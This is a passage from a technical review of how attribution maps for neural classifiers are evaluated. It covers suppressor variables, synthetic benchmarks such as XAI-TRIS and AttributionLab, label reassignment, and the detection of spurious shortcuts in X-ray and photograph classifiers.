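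Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because asking whether a map "accurately reflects the model" leaves open what the map claims about the model, which has to be decided by how the map will be used. Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high card use raise the risk score by 4, but only together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card-use entry alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If that entry was an error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

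How well an input gradient scores depends largely on the choice of criterion. Under infidelity with very small changes to the input, the gradient is close to perfect for any smooth network, because a derivative predicts the effect of such changes. DiffROAR makes a much larger change, removing most of the picture and training a new network on what is left.

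## A variable that helps the model but says nothing about the label

Suppressor variables help a model cancel noise although they have no relation to the label. They occur in real data as well as in the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better by comparing each reading with what is normal for the patient's age. Age then affects the predictions, although age alone does not predict the disease.

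A gradient map of this model would mark age, and researchers disagree about whether that is an error. Age alone is not informative for any patient, so the cause is not feature leakage, in which the gradient marks places that are informative in other inputs.

### The best classifier for two variables

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two numbers. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) The label z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are

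x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂.

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed with mean zero, variances s₁² and s₂², and correlation c. They don't depend on z, so x₂ is independent of the label.

Knowing x₂ still helps, because it reveals part of η₁. The best estimate of η₁ from x₂ is (cs₁/s₂)x₂, so a classifier should subtract that amount from x₁:

x₁ − (cs₁/s₂)x₂ = z + e.

The remaining noise e has variance s₁²(1 − c²) and is independent of x₂, so x₂ cannot reduce it further. Since the classes are equally common and the noise is symmetric, the best classifier predicts +1 when x₁ − (cs₁/s₂)x₂ is positive and −1 when it is negative. The classifier's score is linear, so its gradient is proportional to (1, −cs₁/s₂) at every input. The second entry is zero only if the two noise terms are uncorrelated.

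Wilming and colleagues get the same result by inverting the covariance matrix of the noise, then scale the weights so that their squares add to 1. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio cs₁/s₂ is about 1.012, and the weights are 0.703 for x₁ and −0.711 for x₂. A heat map of gradient magnitudes would therefore show x₂, the uninformative variable, as slightly brighter than x₁, the informative one.

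The best classifier that uses only x₁ is right 86.8% of the time. Adding x₂ raises this to 96.9%, even though x₂ alone predicts the label no better than chance.

Which of the two weights is larger means little, because gradients depend on the variables' units. A one-standard-deviation change in x₁ moves the score almost twice as far as one in x₂. But no choice of units makes the weight of x₂ zero.

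Wilming and colleagues also derived formulas for other measures of importance, two of which appear in the table. The accuracies follow from the same model.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.703 | 0.711 |
| Rise in mean squared error when the weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Rise in mean squared error when the values are shuffled between examples | 1.91 | 0.51 |
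| Accuracy after shuffling (96.9% before) | 50% | 80.9% |

Shuffling x₂ does more harm than leaving it out, because the classifier then subtracts another example's noise. By every measure the classifier depends on x₂, but by the last three it depends much more on x₁. The gradient therefore ranks the two variables in the wrong order, which counts against the gradient-magnitude assumption (A) even if one accepts that x₂ matters.

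### Whether marking the suppressor is an error

Wilming and colleagues propose a tentative definition of importance, under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They call the weight on x₂ inconsistent with this definition. Haufe and colleagues, from the same Berlin group, turn the definition into a test for attribution methods. A method has what they call the statistical association property if every feature it marks as important is associated with the label. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input) and common versions of Shapley values all lack this property.

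Their argument is based on how people use attribution maps. A doctor might judge a model's diagnosis by whether the map marks symptoms of the disease, and a scientist might use the map to find new risk factors. If the map marks a suppressor, the doctor could reject a good model and the scientist could pursue a factor unrelated to the disease.

The opposing view is that a map should describe the model, and this model depends on x₂. For the input (0.4, 1.2), the score is −0.57 and the prediction is −1. Setting x₂ to zero raises the score to 0.28 and changes the prediction to +1. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom that covers this case: if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and receive different predictions, the method must give that feature some importance. No method can satisfy both this axiom and the statistical association property on this classifier.

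The two sides mean different things by "uses". Haufe's group means that the feature is informative about the label, while the other side means that the model's output depends on the feature, so replacing it changes the output. The gradient measures local sensitivity, the third meaning, which agrees with dependence here because the classifier is linear. If a map marks age in the blood pressure example, a reader can conclude that a mistake in the recorded age would change the risk score, but not that the disease is more common at some ages than at others.

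Haufe and colleagues also question whether a model uses a feature that only serves to cancel noise. In an example where x₂ cancels the noise completely, they point out that the output is statistically independent of x₂ and write that interventions on x₂ would not affect it. That is true of only some interventions. When a patient grows older, both their age and their normal blood pressure change, and the model's correction keeps the score the same. But if a clerk mistypes the age, the score changes because the blood pressure reading stays the same, and this is the effect the gradient describes.

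The distinction matters most for attributes such as sex or race. Haufe and colleagues warn that a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute only to remove its influence on other variables. Suppose a test scores one group of applicants ten points lower than equally able applicants from other groups. A model that adds the ten points back has a large gradient for group membership. If an auditor saw this and had the attribute deleted, the model would become biased against that group, which the audit was meant to prevent. The gradient map would still correctly show that changing only the group entry changes the model's score for an applicant.

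Dependence seems the better standard for judging whether gradients highlight what a classifier uses. By that standard, the non-zero weight on x₂ is correct. Haufe's group is right that readers easily take a highlighted feature as evidence about the label, and the gradient doesn't show when that reading is wrong.

### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a benchmark to find out whether suppressors cause similar trouble in neural networks. Its images are 64 pixels square and contain a T or an L made of four blocks, like the pieces in the game Tetris. There is one linear task and three non-linear ones:

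- LIN: One class has a T near the top left and the other an L near the bottom right. The shape is added to the background.
- MULT: The shapes and positions are the same, but the shape multiplies the background values instead.
- RIGID: A T or an L appears anywhere in the image, in any of four rotations.
- XOR: Both shapes are always present in fixed places, and each is either added or subtracted. The class depends on whether the two signs match.

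Each task comes with three backgrounds: white noise, where every pixel varies independently; the same noise after heavy blurring, which makes neighbouring pixels similar; and ImageNet photographs. On the blurred background, a pixel just outside a shape reveals much of the noise under the shape, so it can act as a suppressor.

The accuracies suggest the models took advantage of this. On the linear task, logistic regression reached 89.7% on white noise and 100% on the blurred background, although the shape had only two-thirds of the relative weight on the blurred background. The most natural explanation is that the model estimated the noise from nearby pixels and subtracted it.

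Clark and colleagues trained an MLP and a small convolutional network on every task, with 40,000 images per dataset. They compared 16 attribution methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, LRP, LIME and several approximations of Shapley values. They also included four baselines that don't use the network: the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors, random numbers, and the image with its negative values removed.

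One score measures how far the importance in a map would have to move to match the shape, and another measures the share of importance that lies on the shape. On the tasks where each class's shape has its own place, both places count as correct, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L.

Most methods did worse on the blurred background than on white noise. The scores of individual methods appear only as box plots, so there are no exact figures for plain gradients. But for the MLP on RIGID with a blurred background, the Laplace filter scored better than every other method, including the plain gradient.

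This result looks worse for the attribution methods than it is. The networks could learn RIGID only with a strong signal, which left sharp-edged shapes on a smooth background, and an edge detector finds these easily. Clark and colleagues recommend caution with the RIGID results. The edge detector has no access to the network, so its success also shows that a high score means only that a map has found the shape.

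The comparison between backgrounds has a weakness too, because the relative strength of the shape also changed in three of the four tasks. On MULT, it was 0.64 for white noise and 0.04 for blurred noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) controls for this on XOR by keeping the strength of the shapes fixed while gradually replacing white noise with blurred noise in images of 8 by 8 pixels. Every existing method it compared did worse as the share of blurred noise grew, so correlation in the background makes these maps less accurate by the benchmark's standard.

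Suppressors may not explain all the misplaced importance. In RIGID, the shape moves, so feature leakage could place importance outside it even on white noise. A controlled 2026 study by the same group, summarised by Haufe and colleagues, found that attribution methods favour visually striking features whether or not they are informative, and even when the training images did not contain them.

XOR also exposes a problem in the definition of importance. Each shape is added as often as it is subtracted in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Haufe and colleagues state their property for single features, and by that wording every pixel in these images is unimportant, even those in the shapes. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that are associated with the label "by construction". This is sensible, but it means association alone does not separate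 informative features from suppressors, since a suppressor and an XOR pixel are both useless alone and useful in combination. Telling them apart requires knowing how the data arose, which is hard for someone working with a collection of photographs rather than images they made themselves.

### From weights to patterns

For linear models, a simple remedy is the Pattern method, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014. It reports each variable's covariance with the model's score across the data, instead of the variable's weight. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs gives these covariances. In the two-variable example, the score depends only on z and the leftover noise e, both of which are independent of x₂, so the method gives x₁ a positive value and x₂ exactly zero.

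Two earlier extensions to deep networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, did well on the linear task of XAI-TRIS but were weaker on most of the others. Gjølbye and colleagues propose a different extension, PatternLocal, which works around one image at a time:

1. Describe the image with a manageable set of features, such as its pixels or small patches called superpixels.
2. Fit a linear model that approximates the network near this image, usually with LIME. Its weights are w.
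3. Describe the training images with the same features h, and compute the linear model's output ỹ = w·h for each.
4. Measure how each feature varies with ỹ across the training images, giving more weight to those that resemble the image in question.

The result is

a = Cov(h, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ),

where λ is a constant that stabilises the estimate. Gjølbye and colleagues use ỹ and not the true label because they want to explain the model, not the task.

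They illustrate the method with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent random numbers and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. A good classifier uses x₃ to remove d from the other two inputs, so its gradient with respect to x₃ is usually non-zero. They derive that PatternLocal gives x₃ a value of exactly zero, whatever the size of the neighbourhood.

That last claim is too strong. The derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but the inputs are less correlated within a small neighbourhood. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d are normally distributed with variance 1, and PatternLocal weights each training example by a Gaussian of variance 1 centred on the input. Where the gradient is proportional to (1, 3, 2), PatternLocal then gives values proportional to (2, 4, 1). The suppressor's share falls from a third to a seventh, but not to zero. As the neighbourhood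 shrinks further, the result approaches the plain gradient. In the paper's simulation, the suppressor's importance did fall almost to zero, which would fit a wide neighbourhood. A wider neighbourhood therefore removes suppressors more fully but describes the network's behaviour near one image less accurately.

PatternLocal can also make the opposite error and highlight a feature the network ignores, because a feature that varies with the output still has a positive covariance with ỹ. For example, it could mark an X-ray timestamp that predicts the diagnosis but plays no part in the network's calculation. The plain gradient for that timestamp would be zero, so someone checking for a shortcut could see that the network doesn't use it.

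Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on the LIN, XOR and RIGID tasks from XAI-TRIS, with white and blurred backgrounds. For the MLP, it clearly beat all other methods on XOR with either background and on RIGID with the white one. On RIGID with a blurred background, it beat the other attribution methods but was no better than the edge detectors and sometimes worse.

In the example maps, they found the improvement most noticeable on white noise backgrounds. Those backgrounds contain no suppressors, so part of the benefit must come from something else. Averaging over many training images probably also removes speckle, which would help on any background.

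### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Gjølbye and colleagues also used a more realistic benchmark, built from MRI scans of 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. It has 7,500 slices from these scans, each with three to five artificial lesions added. The lesions in a slice are either all compact or all irregular, and a classifier has to tell which. The correct map marks the lesions. The convolutional network for this test was more than 90% accurate.

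This may be a less direct test of suppressors than XAI-TRIS. According to the formula in the paper, a fixed value replaces the brain tissue at each lesion pixel. That leaves little noise inside a lesion for the network to cancel using the surrounding pixels, although it could still use them in other ways.

The table gives average results, first for whole maps and then for only the parts with importance above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. Distance measures how far the importance lies from the lesions. Lower values are better in every column.

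| Method | Distance, whole map | Importance outside lesions, whole map | Distance, above 0.9 | Importance outside lesions, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 93.3% | 0.171 | 80.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89.4% | 0.166 | 53.8% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 95.6% | 0.185 | 100% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97.1% | 0.196 | 97.6% |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 96.9% | 0.102 | 82.7% |

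These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" on both benchmarks. On whole maps, PatternLocal does worse than the plain gradient on both measures. Above the threshold, it has the smallest distance, but Integrated Gradients puts far more of its importance inside the lesions. However, the gradient methods vary greatly from slice to slice, and Gjølbye and colleagues estimate that these methods' strongest marks are in the right place only about half the time.

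Some of PatternLocal's disadvantage comes from its superpixels, which don't follow the outlines of the lesions and so include healthy tissue. LIME also used superpixels, so it is the fairest comparison. PatternLocal is only slightly better than LIME on whole maps, but its distance above the threshold is about half of LIME's.

PatternLocal also requires representative training data, with enough examples near the image in question, which may be unavailable if the data are private. The same feature must also mean roughly the same thing in every image. Brain scans taken from a standard angle meet this condition fairly well, but in ordinary photographs the same patch may show a face in one image and sky in another.

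The experiments also had correct maps to tune against, which real applications lack. For each dataset, Gjølbye and colleagues ran 200 trials to choose PatternLocal's settings, including the size of the neighbourhood, and kept the settings whose maps best matched the known shapes or lesions. They tuned LIME in the same way, while the plain gradient has no settings to tune. Someone explaining a real network would have to choose the neighbourhood size without knowing how much of a suppressor's weight remained.

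## Making sure which feature the network uses: reassigned labels and hand-set weights

A network can use a planted feature to find the label, but after training it may not. Scoring maps against a planted shape works only if the trained network relies on the whole shape and nothing else. *AttributionLab* explains why this can fail by citing what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect: many models can be equally accurate while using different information. A network that tells squares from circles could be equally accurate using the whole square, its straight sides or only its corners.

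The paper's demonstration is the two-image network described earlier, which scored 100% on the edge objects alone but 50% on the equally informative central ones. The paper concludes that the network completely ignored the central objects, which is a little too strong. With one test image per class, 50% means one right answer and one wrong. A network that gave the same answer to both images could still have a score that responds to the central objects, but too weakly to change the answer. The example does show that perfect accuracy is not enough to tell how much a network relies on each of two informative objects.

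Larger datasets have the same problem. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth, Ribeiro and Shah re-examined a 2020 benchmark in which dogs and birds each had their own kind of background. Its makers found that a network was very accurate on the backgrounds alone, and concluded that a correct map should mark only the background. But a network trained on the same images was also very accurate on the animals alone.

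One solution is to check the network after training. For text classifiers, Sarpong and Commey recommend inserting words that give away the label, verifying that the trained model uses them, and only then testing whether an attribution method ranks those words near the top. Researchers can also make high accuracy impossible without the planted feature, or set the network's weights by hand.

### Labels that the original photograph cannot predict

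Zhou and colleagues modify a collection of ordinary photographs in two steps:

1. Give every photograph a new label. With two classes, keep the original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, regardless of what the photograph shows.
2. Alter a limited part of the photograph in a way that depends on the new label, for example by stamping a watermark on every image whose new label is positive.

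Suppose a classifier ignores the alteration and identifies the original label with accuracy q. It gets the new label right if it identified the original correctly and the label was kept, or if it was wrong and the label was flipped. Its accuracy on the new labels is therefore

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

This is a weighted average of r and 1 − r, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. If r is 0.8, a classifier that recognises the original class 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that always recognises it scores 80%. A classifier that uses the watermark can score 100%.

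A network whose accuracy exceeds the bound must rely on the altered region. If its output depended only on pixels outside that region, it would depend only on the original photograph, and its accuracy could not exceed the bound. The region must include every pixel that any possible alteration could change, whatever the image's class, because the absence of a watermark is also evidence of the class. Zhou and colleagues call this the joint effective region.

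With more than two classes, the bound is the largest entry in the table of probabilities that each original class becomes each new one. A network could beat the bound by luck on a small test set, but with 200 test images and r = 0.5, the chance of at least 60% accuracy without using the alteration is about 0.3%, and the chance of at least 95% is around 10⁻⁴⁴.

### What the maps found in the bird photographs

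Zhou and colleagues applied the procedure to photographs of easily confused bird species, with 1,000 training images per class. They used five alterations: a watermark, blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noise. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with r = 0.5, so that only the alteration predicted the label, and kept the 70% that were more than 95% accurate. For each map, they computed the share of total attribution inside the joint effective region and expected it to be close to 100%.

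None of the five methods tested (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values) was consistently close. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but the region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%. The results for plain gradients appear only in plots. Most methods also failed to track the network's growing reliance on the alteration as its accuracy rose during training. The maps often marked a watermark better than the place where one was missing.

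The same approach works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The networks predicted these labels with over 97% accuracy. Attention weights set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a review, yet articles received only 8.6% of the total weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

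These results are bad for the methods, but the 100% standard is too strict. Zhou and colleagues write that features outside the region "absolutely cannot contribute" to the high accuracy, but their bound shows only that those features cannot produce it on their own. Some photographs are dark to begin with, so comparing the centre with its surroundings would help a network detect that the centre has been dimmed. The surrounding pixels would then be suppressor variables, and a map that marked them would correctly show what the network depends on. This objection is weaker for the watermark, which is recognisable by itself.

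In another respect, the standard is too lenient. The watermark appears at a random place inside a rectangle, and the whole rectangle counts as correct. A gradient map that highlighted every place the watermark could appear would score 100%, even though that pattern is feature leakage. In BlockMNIST, the digit can be in either half, so the joint effective region is the entire image and every map would score 100%. Label reassignment establishes which region a network relies on across a dataset, but not which pixels mattered in one image.

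### A network that counts colours

*AttributionLab* avoids the uncertainty about training by setting all the network's weights by hand. Its images contain patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and the task is to name the patch colour that covers the most pixels. The first layers compare each pixel with a list of colours, convolutional layers add up the matches for each colour, and the last layers output the totals as logits. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small ResNet.

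Every patch pixel adds exactly one to the total for its colour, so the correct map is known. It gives all patch pixels equal importance and background pixels none. After softmax, each patch pixel raises the probability of its own colour and lowers the probabilities of the others.

The colour check is built from a detector for a single whole number. To detect 5, the network first computes whether x is greater than 4 and whether it is greater than 5, using

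G₄(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − 4) − ReLU(x − 5)),

G₅(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − 5) − ReLU(x − 6)),

and then outputs ReLU(G₄(x) − G₅(x)).

| x | G₄ | G₅ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255. The network adds the outputs of three such detectors, one per channel, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, so the result is 1 only when all three values match.

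This detector's output peaks at x = 5. The slope is +1 just below 5 and −1 just above, so the derivative does not exist at 5. Automatic differentiation, which software uses to compute gradients, still returns a number there. It multiplies and adds the slopes of the individual units, using a fixed slope, s, for any ReLU whose input is exactly zero. A hand calculation gives a derivative of 1 − s for G₄ and s² for G₅, so the returned derivative for the detector is 1 − s − s².

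| Slope assigned to ReLU at zero | Derivative returned at x = 5 |
|---|---|
| 0 (the usual choice) | +1 |
| 1/2 | +1/4 |
| 1 | −1 |

The network's output is the same under all three conventions, but the gradient changes size and even sign. Under the usual convention, the logit for a colour has a derivative of +1 for each channel of every pixel of that colour and 0 for all other pixels. A heat map of gradient magnitudes would therefore show exactly which pixels the network counts. But the derivative of +1 is wrong about sensitivity, because it implies that making a pixel slightly redder would raise the count, when any change to the red value lowers it.

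### Baselines and removal tests against a known answer

Since the correct map is known, *AttributionLab* can measure how much a method's settings matter. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of a map's attribution that falls on the right pixels with the share of the right pixels' importance that the map recovers. A method fails if its score is below 0.5.

Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), and failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0), the default in many applications. Although the two shades look almost the same, a background pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero when it matches the baseline, and can get a nonzero one when the baseline is black, because it then differs by 20 in each channel. Occlusion also passed with the right colour and failed with the wrong one. Ordinary photographs have no true background colour, so the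 same correction isn't possible for them.

In its other main experiment, the paper adds channels that imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar images. They switch on at any pixel whose colour is neither on the list nor the background colour, and random connections feed them into the totals. The paper then examines three common tests that alter the image without retraining the network. Insertion adds pixels in order of their supposed importance, and Deletion removes them in that order. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of N pixels and measures how well the change in output tracks those pixels' total attribution.

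Each test ranks the attribution methods from best to worst. The table gives the rank correlation between that ranking and the one based on the known answer, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| With erratic behaviour on unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Without it | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Insertion is useless as a guide when unfamiliar colours disturb the network. It was not very good without them either, so unfamiliar inputs explain only part of the problem. The designers also chose how these colours disturb the network, so the drops are not estimates of what happens in a trained network. They do confirm a suspicion about removal tests that researchers could not check before, because here the correct answer is known.

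### Whether a hand-set network is a fair test

AttributionLab concedes that its network does not fully resemble a trained one. It argues that developers present attribution methods as suitable for any network of a broad kind, so a method's failure on one such network refutes that claim. Passing the test does not show that a method works on other networks.

This is a good argument against a universal claim, but most users would be satisfied with a method that works on ordinary trained networks. In those networks, failures caused by a detector that responds to one value out of 256 may be rare. The objection is even stronger for plain gradients, because feature leakage occurs when training favours large margins. The colour network has no gradient over the background because its designers set the weights that way. A hand-set network can test whether a map describes a given computation correctly,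 but it cannot show which computation training will produce.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, accept this limit and say that replicating real-world scenarios is not their goal. They offer a collection of small networks with hand-set weights, each isolating one kind of behaviour, as a unit test does in software engineering. One network tests Srinivas and Fleuret's point about shared logit terms. Some of its inputs add the same amount to every logit, so a correct map should not highlight them. The collection also includes trained versions of the networks, so a researcher can check whether a failure also occurs in a trained network.

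### How benchmarks from 2026 define the right answer

Some recent benchmarks still infer which features the network uses from the data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* pastes shapes onto crowded scenes and treats the complete shape as the correct map. Its networks are about 99% accurate on test images with new scenes, which is good evidence that they don't classify by the background. But they may not use the complete shape, since a network could recognise a filled square from its corners and a spot in the middle.

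*AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains networks on tables of 20 numbers and evaluates their maps against the function that generated the labels. In its linear dataset, each of three classes has a score, a weighted sum of five of the numbers plus noise, and the label is the class with the highest score. The correct importance of a number for a class is its weight times its distance from the average, ignoring the sign. The networks were 92.1% accurate.

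Even a perfect network may not match that answer. Adding the same amount to all three classes' weights for one of the numbers changes the "correct" importances, but every example keeps the same highest-scoring class and therefore the same label. The same map could therefore get different grades on two versions of the benchmark with identical data, and no network could learn from the data which version the data came from.

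Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the correct importance of each feature by intervening on the trained network. They build on FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of computer-drawn birds whose class depends on parts such as the beak, wings and tail. The importance of a part is the network's output for the complete bird minus its output for the bird without that part. The training images include birds with missing parts, which removes much of the uncertainty about unfamiliar images. The importance values stay valid even if the network has learned the task badly.

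They also applied the method to other data, including black-and-white silhouettes of the birds and tables of three numbers between 0 and 1. For the tables, the intervention lowers one number by 0.01. Similarity measures how much a map overlaps with the right answer, and its maximum is 1. AUC measures how well a map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

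| Method | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, AUC | Tables, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.560 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the better results on tables to the simplicity of the data. For the plain gradient, the choice of intervention probably matters more, since the effect of changing a number by only 0.01 is almost a gradient by construction. Integrated Gradients instead describes the change in output along the path from a baseline of zero. For the silhouettes, the intervention removes an entire part and assigns the same importance to all its pixels. This favours LIME, which also works with whole regions, and penalises a gradient concentrated on an outline.

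An intervention can also miss a feature that the network uses. If a network can recognise a bird by either its beak or its tail, removing only one changes little, so each appears unimportant when tested alone. Removing both would reveal that the network depends on them.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth through a series of choices, even the "known truths" of synthetic data. They write about machine-learning datasets in general, and recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. This seems right for attribution maps. Once a researcher has fixed the network, the output and the intervention, the effect can be measured, but different interventions are equally legitimate and can produce different rankings. A benchmark could report how well a map predicts the effects of a tiny change, of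 removing a part, and of replacing it with one from another class.

### The blanking check in BlockMNIST

BlockMNIST meets the condition that label reassignment was designed to create, because a network that used only the null block could not exceed 50% accuracy. The networks' high accuracy therefore proves that they rely on the digit. The blanking check shows only that removing the null block almost never changes the predicted class.

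Any check that changes the patch in BlockMNIST produces images unlike the training data. Zhou and colleagues advise against measuring a feature's contribution by blacking out everything else, because networks may behave unreasonably on such images. They propose averaging over the natural images that share the feature. In BlockMNIST, this would mean keeping the digit and varying the other half, but that half always contains the same patch. Training the network on blanked images too, as FunnyBirds does, would avoid the problem, but the result would apply to a newly trained network and not to those that Shah and colleagues examined.

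The check also doesn't show which part of the digit the network uses. A network that tells 0 from 1 might use only the presence or absence of ink in the middle, in which case a map that left most of the 0 dark would be correct. This matters less here than in most benchmarks, because Shah and colleagues counted only the highly ranked pixels that fell in the null block and did not penalise a map for missing parts of the digit. Their conclusion requires the network not to use the null block, which is much easier to check than whether it uses the whole digit.

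## Searching for a planted shortcut without being told what it is

The blanking check on BlockMNIST works because the experimenters knew which part of the image might matter and could remove it. Someone inspecting a classifier before a hospital starts using it often doesn't know which part to remove. The network may rely on an unnoticed shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task.

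Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. If she suspected the tag, she could test it without a saliency map by pasting it onto other X-rays and checking whether the diagnosis changed. A map would help her most if she didn't suspect the tag, but that case is also harder, and most earlier tests had assumed that the searcher knew what to look for.

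### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues used X-rays of hands sorted into five age groups, X-rays of knees graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They altered the training images of one class by adding a tag with the letters "MGH", adding a pair of vertical stripes, or blurring the background. For the hands, the altered class was pre-puberty. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50, with five runs for each condition.

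They then tested whether each network had learned the shortcut. They added the artifact to images that lacked it and that the network did not assign to the altered class, then counted how many switched to that class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every artifact and every class.

This check intervenes on the trained network, so it is better evidence that the network depends on a feature than high accuracy on altered images is. But like the blanking check, it counts only changed predictions.

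The attribution methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. The paper compares maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and well below 0.1 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, it treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The target map marks only the artifact. These are the results for plain gradients:

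| Artifact | Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | spurious network on tagged images, and the target | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Tag | normal network on tagged images, and the same target | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Tag | spurious and normal networks, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Tag | spurious and normal networks, both on clean images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
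| Blur | spurious network on blurred images, and the target | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Blur | spurious and normal networks, both on blurred images | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Blur | spurious and normal networks, both on clean images | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The first row shows that when the network relies on a tag and the image contains one, the gradient map highlights it moderately well. Guided Backprop did better, at 0.76 to 0.88. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can confirm reliance on a visible artifact if the user already suspects it, chooses images that contain it, and computes the map for the class associated with the artifact.

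### Why a blur leaves no mark

With the blurred background, the similarity to the target falls to between 0.13 and 0.29. The spurious network's map looks more like the normal network's map than like the correct map.

A simple blur detector shows how a gradient can miss the feature a network depends on. Suppose a network measures sharpness by summing the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and predicts pre-puberty when the total is low. Its input is a row of eight pixels, where the first four are blurred background and the last four are sharp bone.

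| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Size of the gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 18 | 24 | 24 | 12 |

Giving the background the same sharp pattern as the bone would raise the total from 117 to 252, which could easily change the prediction. But the gradient is zero over most of the background, because a small change to one pixel in a flat area has almost no effect on a squared difference. The map therefore marks the bone, which would reassure a radiologist.

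Trained networks may detect blur in some other way, but a correct map would still be faintly bright over most of the image, and a viewer who wasn't thinking about blur would have trouble interpreting it. A tag is easier to interpret because the bright spot has a shape people recognise.

The numbers for blur are less reliable than those for the tag. For plain gradients on blurred hand X-rays, the main measure gives 0.21, but an appendix table gives 0.70 for what appears to be the same comparison under a different name. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

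### Marks on a tag that the network ignores

The other failure is in the second row of the table. When Adebayo and colleagues put a tag on an image and gave it to a normal network, the gradient map resembled one that marks only the tag. For the dogs, the resemblance was closer for the normal network (0.76) than for the network that used the tag (0.71).

Some of these marks may be correct, because a normal network's score can be sensitive to the tag even when the tag doesn't change the predicted class. Adebayo and colleagues tested no adversarially trained networks, so they also suggest that the findings of Shah and colleagues may explain some of their own results. Feature leakage doesn't explain this result well, though, because a normal network's training presumably never linked the label to the tag's location.

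False alarms, whatever their cause, make a map less informative whether or not it marks the tag. Similarity scores are not error rates, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 10 of 100 networks rely on a tag, and the map marks the tag for 9 of them.

| How often the map marks the tag in networks that ignore it | If the tag is marked | If the tag is not marked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 of 18 networks rely on it | 1 of 82 relies on it |
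| 80% | 9 of 81 rely on it | 1 of 19 relies on it |

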